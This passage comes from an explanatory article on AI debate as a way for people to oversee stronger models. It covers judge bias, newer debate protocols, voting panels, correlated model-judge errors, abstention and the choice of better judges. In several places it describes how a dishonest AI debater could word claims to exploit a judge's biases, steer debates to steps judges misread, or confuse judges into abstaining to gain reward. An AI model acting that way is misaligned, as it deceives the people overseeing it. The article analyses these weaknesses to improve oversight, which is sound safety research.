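Bob's estimates don't stop the judge from misreading the last claim. A reader discussing the protocol imagined people who find any positive-sounding claim probable and any negative-sounding one improbable. Alice writes the smaller claims, so she could word them to suit this bias. Bob could predict the judge's mistake and adjust his estimate to match, but then his estimates for different claims might contradict each other, and Alice would earn points for that. Irving replied that systematic bias is "a big issue" and can make the answer wrong before the rules of debate become relevant.

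The judge may also have to decide whether pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they ask whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces were independent. A judge could easily mistake three studies that rely on the same faulty data for three separate confirmations.

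Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving said that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she might make arguments Bob can't defend against. Training is another obstacle, since Guan and Hou failed to get small models to learn the game. Their experiment also didn't include deliberately hidden flaws, so it couldn't test whether the rules work against obfuscation.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues simplified the rules. Alice now says whether each smaller claim is true, and Bob never has to know which one is false. He can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or pick a smaller claim at random, with probabilities he works out from the structure of the argument. If he picks a claim, the debate continues there.

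Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a wrong one. If this happens at each of five levels, he exposes her in about one debate in 1,000. Catching her with 95% probability therefore takes around 3,000 debates, whereas checking every branch, with 99 papers at each level, would take 9.5 billion judgements. If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one wrong paper would change the result, and she loses even if all 50 are sound.

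Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do much better on such problems if they treat the judge as a black box that returns only verdicts. Doing much better would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like computer code.

### Looking for the disagreement together

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the models collaborate instead of compete. Two strong models answer a question separately. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the fact or step behind the disagreement. In each of up to five turns, each model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model, acting as judge, then reads the discussion and gives the final answer. If the strong models still disagree, the judge should have a smaller, clearer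 point to check.

The researchers tested this on about 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions where exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Joint search for the crux | 62.1% |
| The more accurate of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

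Picking at random between the two answers would have scored 50%, since one was always right. Debate gave these judges almost no useful information, and the joint search beat it in 10 of 12 combinations of models and question sets. But using the more accurate model's first answer, without any discussion, would have done slightly better than the joint search.

The gain also depended heavily on which models took part. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the joint search scored 67.6%, compared with 46.3% for debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 56.5%, compared with 52.2% for debate and 59.3% for two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on the wrong answer more often than the right one, and the judges' accuracy fell below 40%. A stronger judge did slightly better with debate.

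The judge's understanding hardly mattered. GPT-4o-mini adopted the models' shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed, and had to settle an unresolved dispute in only 12 cases. The method therefore spares a judge from following a difficult dispute, but does not stop the judge from believing whatever the experts agree on. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap", and such answers must account for most of the judges' errors.

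They assume the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a dishonest model would threaten their method as much as it threatens debate. They also didn't use the method for training, where the judge's trust would be a larger problem because two models rewarded for convincing a judge like this one would only have to agree with each other.

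## Do panels, abstention or training make judges more reliable?

Better rules don't stop a judge from misreading the last step of a debate, so developers may also need better judges. In 2018, the inventors of AI debate listed five possible remedies in case belief bias made people poor judges:

1. Let several randomly chosen judges vote.
2. Find out who judges well and give those people more weight.
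3. Change the instructions or the conditions under which people judge.
4. Identify the questions that people can't judge reliably.
5. Teach people to judge better, or let them practise.

These remedies might only need to produce judges above the minimum level of ability mentioned earlier. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate would amplify the biases of judges below that level. Irving and Askell stress that this is only an intuition and that the level may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many.

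### What a vote can do

Suppose three judges each decide correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of:

*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

A majority vote strengthens whichever tendency the judges already have. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority of seven 71%. If each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of three is right 43% of the time, and a majority of seven 39%.

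An average accuracy of 60% can hide both tendencies. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time on three-quarters of questions, but only 15% of the time on the rest, because those turn on a step that most people misread. A majority vote of seven such judges is right 70% of the time overall, but its accuracy rises to 93% on the ordinary questions and falls to 1% on the others. A dishonest debater who can steer every debate to the misread step would beat a single judge 85% of the time and the panel 99% of the time. Adding more judges could never raise the panel's overall accuracy above 75%.

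A majority vote works much better against a mistake that only a few people make. If one person in five thinks that 91 is prime, a dishonest debater who always faces such a person can win every debate about whether it is. If seven people chosen at random vote instead, the debater wins with the same lie about 3% of the time.

The number of votes needed to accept an objection also matters. Take the credulous judge from earlier (s = 0.95, b = 0.7) and the sceptical one (s = 0.3, b = 0.05), who are each right 62.5% of the time alone. With seven independent judges of the same kind, and half the claims true, accuracy is:

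| Votes needed to accept an objection | Seven credulous judges | Seven sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 81% |
| Four (a majority) | 56% | 56% |
| Seven (unanimous) | 81% | 50% |

A majority vote makes both kinds of judge less accurate, because credulous judges usually accept bogus objections and sceptical ones usually reject fatal ones. Requiring unanimity to accept an objection corrects for credulity. Similarly, in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a panel of models accepts an AI-written database query only when every model approves it. To choose the right rule, developers would have to know which way their judges lean on the questions being debated.

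### When judges share their mistakes

Independence is a poor assumption for panels of AI models. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of overlapping errors on a panel of K judges. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the panel reduces random error only as much as this many independent judges would:

*K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)*

Seven judges are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.1, but to barely more than one if it is 0.95.

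Measured correlations can be close to that upper figure. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for juries of Qwen3 models on one test, and 0.664 to 0.706 for juries of MiniMax models. Forecasts that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine percentage points. Allowing for the correlation cut the typical forecasting error to less than one point. Combining models from different companies did not make their errors independent when they all received the same prompt.

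Panels of models add little to a good single judge. The best three-model panel in *SLMJury* scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best model alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best model beat the whole panel because weaker judges that made similar errors outvoted it.

Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judging model called Jev was confident but wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three large language models was the same wrong answer. The answer key may be mistaken in some of these cases, but a developer who treated the models' agreement as confirmation would have accepted nearly all of Jev's answers in this set.

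### People voting after a debate

People probably differ from one another more than copies of a model do. Carro and colleagues tested panels of people partly because other researchers had argued that juries could limit judge hacking. After the experiment, they grouped people who had read the same debate and answered separately into 72 panels of three. The panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards by simple majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by stated confidence.

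Most of this gain came from the debate, since the same voting rule applied before and after it. Single judges in the three samples averaged 59% after debate, so weighted voting may have added about six points. But the weighted vote's 65.3% comes from only 72 groups, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 75%. The weighted vote was right for 47 groups and the simple majority for 45, so weighting by confidence made little difference.

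The groups' earlier beliefs mattered far more. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members had started with the correct general belief about the topic, but only 44% of the time when most had started with the false one. The corresponding figures for individual judges in the main debate sample were 70% and 44%, so voting seems to have helped only the groups where most members started with the correct belief.

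Talking about the debate afterwards didn't help either. In one sample, 127 people discussed it in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. In another sample, 105 people each discussed the debate with two language models that argued opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

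Earlier research on crowds found that even one-minute discussions in small groups could improve collective estimates. One possible explanation for the difference is that members of those crowds had different information to share. People who have just read the same debate have seen the same arguments, so they may have little to tell one another.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of language models discuss debates. They instructed some models to hold the correct general belief and others the false one, so that either side could be in the minority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for the others. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

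When outnumbered, models that were right gave up their answer 26% of the time, while models that were wrong adopted the right answer only 18% of the time. Forcing panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Expanding panels from three judges to seven brought no reliable improvement.

Discussion raised the scores of seven-member panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The models also had different invented backgrounds, so the gain might have come from those instead of the mixture of models. On this evidence, developers who use several judges should collect their verdicts separately before letting them talk.

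### Declining to give a verdict

A judge who can't settle a debate could refuse to choose a winner. Irving and Askell call giving up on some questions "our most powerful intervention". They think inaction is usually safe because people can postpone a dangerous decision and gather more evidence, although some decisions can't wait, such as which way to steer a car whose brakes have failed.

Developers need some way to tell when the judge should refuse to decide. A debater can argue that the question is too hard, as in the long board game with a hundred-move limit. The inventors of debate also suggested asking the judge for an opinion at several points in the debate. If the judge is still changing sides after every statement near the end, the debate has settled nothing and developers can discard it.

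A settled opinion may still be wrong. In a study by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. A judge who consistently misreads the deciding step might settle on the wrong answer early and never change it.

Judges' confidence was more informative after debates. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. In 1,000 debates, this filter would keep 207 right verdicts and 69 wrong ones, and discard 406 right verdicts and 318 wrong ones. The 75% figure is based on fewer than a hundred verdicts.

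Discarding verdicts is a serious problem for someone who needs an answer, because nearly three-quarters of debates produce none. It may be less of a problem in training. By the measure used earlier, developers need enough debates for the advantage of honesty to reach twice its standard error. If true and false claims lead to discarded verdicts equally often, that takes about 37 debates of each kind without the filter and about 22 with it, including those that yield no verdict.

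That calculation assumes that debaters can't influence the judge's confidence. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1 and an abstention scores 0. A dishonest debater with a 20% chance of winning a clear debate would average −0.6 points. Confusing the judge into abstaining would raise that to 0, so training would reward dishonest debaters for doing it.

Counting an abandoned debate as a loss for both sides removes this incentive, but it also discourages an honest debater from raising a flaw that is hard to explain, as in Kovařík's example of the confused judge. Developers could instead treat every abandoned debate as a rejection of the proposed answer, but then an opponent could block a true answer by creating enough doubt. If only confident verdicts earn a reward, a debater learns to make the judge confident, whether or not the judge is right.

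A safer approach would be to decide in advance which kinds of question people judge badly and exclude them, whatever the judge says about a particular debate. Debaters couldn't change that decision by muddling their arguments. But developers would first have to identify those kinds of question by testing judges on questions with known answers.

### Choosing better judges

Some people may be much better judges than others. Irving and Askell point to the Good Judgment Project, a study of forecasting in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and improved with practice and in teams. A short course in probability also helped forecasters in general, and the benefit lasted one to two years. Irving and Askell hope that researchers could likewise find or train "superjudges".

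Unlike forecasters, judges of questions that nobody can check never learn whether they were right. Developers could choose judges by their scores on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Expertise in one subject often fails to transfer to others, although the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer better. Tests of reasoning could also help developers choose judges, because researchers have partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

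Another suggestion is to choose judges who tend to agree with the majority, as Khan and colleagues partly did for their debates. This works well for screening out careless judges, but badly when most judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the majority misreads ten questions in a hundred. A judge who gets all hundred right agrees with the majority on only 90, while one who makes the same ten mistakes and no others agrees on all hundred, so selection by agreement would rank the less accurate judge higher.

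### Scepticism and discernment

Signal detection theory, the source of the earlier distinction between a judge's sensitivity and the threshold for accepting an objection, can show what kind of help a judge needs. It measures sensitivity by a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

*d′ = z(s) − z(b)*

The function z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A judge with s = 0.9 and b = 0.1 has a d′ of 2.56, and one with s = 0.6 and b = 0.5 has a d′ of 0.25.

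The credulous and sceptical judges in the table are equally discerning (both have a d′ of 1.12) and differ only in their thresholds. With the best threshold, each would be right 71% of the time instead of 62.5%, and could improve further only by getting better at telling bogus objections from valid ones. A warning about bogus objections could help the credulous judge by raising their threshold. If it raised the sceptic's threshold by the amount the credulous judge needs to reach 71%, the sceptic's accuracy would fall to about 52%.

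Research on courts suggests that warnings mostly change how readily jurors convict. In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015), 335 mock jurors watched a 35-minute murder trial in which the eyewitness identification was either weak or strong. Some heard New Jersey's instruction, which explains how memory fails and how police can influence a witness. Those who heard a standard instruction instead had 2.55 times the odds of convicting. But the New Jersey instruction didn't make jurors any better at telling a weak identification from a strong one.

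Expert witnesses have had much the same effect. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes 12 studies from before 1995 on expert testimony about eyewitnesses. The testimony made jurors more sceptical in ten of them. Researchers could check for better discernment in eight of the studies and found it in only two. A debater who warns the judge that the opponent is using a trick may have the same limited effect, unless the debater also shows why the particular argument fails.

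Professionals may also not follow checklists. American courts use scoring sheets such as the Public Safety Assessment, which combines nine factors to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence on such tools. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Yet these kinds of tools have changed judges' decisions modestly at most, and judges often override them. This is only indirect evidence about debate, because predicting whether someone will reoffend is a different task from following an argument. Still, it suggests that developers should check whether judges use a checklist as well as whether it is accurate.

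Other changes to the judge's task have mixed support. Research cited by debate's inventors found that people score higher on science tests when they are asked what is known instead of what they believe. Two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, but another did not. Developers also have to weigh giving judges more time per debate against having them judge more debates.

### Research on the judge

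The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) turned many of these possibilities into research questions in *Cognitive Science*, its August 2025 research agenda. For example, AISI asks whether to give less weight to a person's unsure verdicts or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The first method gives the most influence to a judge who is always certain, while the second can reduce that judge's influence.

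AISI also asks how people use help from weaker AI systems. People may ignore good advice out of overconfidence, or follow bad advice because they trust the system too much. An assistant that checks the debaters' calculations could make a judge more discerning, but if it only names a winner, a judge who follows it makes the assistant's errors instead of their own.

The forum proposal mentioned earlier would have people rate the truth of every smaller claim in a debate and state their confidence in each rating. Researchers could then calculate d′ for each claim and check whether people are more accurate when they are more confident. A separate model, trained on data from psychology experiments, would flag claims likely to exploit a bias. The proposal's author accepts that the model might flag honest claims and miss manipulative ones, and hasn't tested it.

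A high average d′, like a high average accuracy, can hide a negative d′ on a particular kind of step, where bogus objections look more convincing than fatal ones. Researchers would therefore have to calculate d′ separately for each kind of step.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), distinguish biased judgement from verification limited by expertise. Voting and selection can reduce biases that only some people have. If nobody on the panel can follow the deciding step, the panel members need to learn the subject or get a better explanation. A judge could learn in an afternoon that left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, but someone would have to know beforehand that the debate would depend on this fact.
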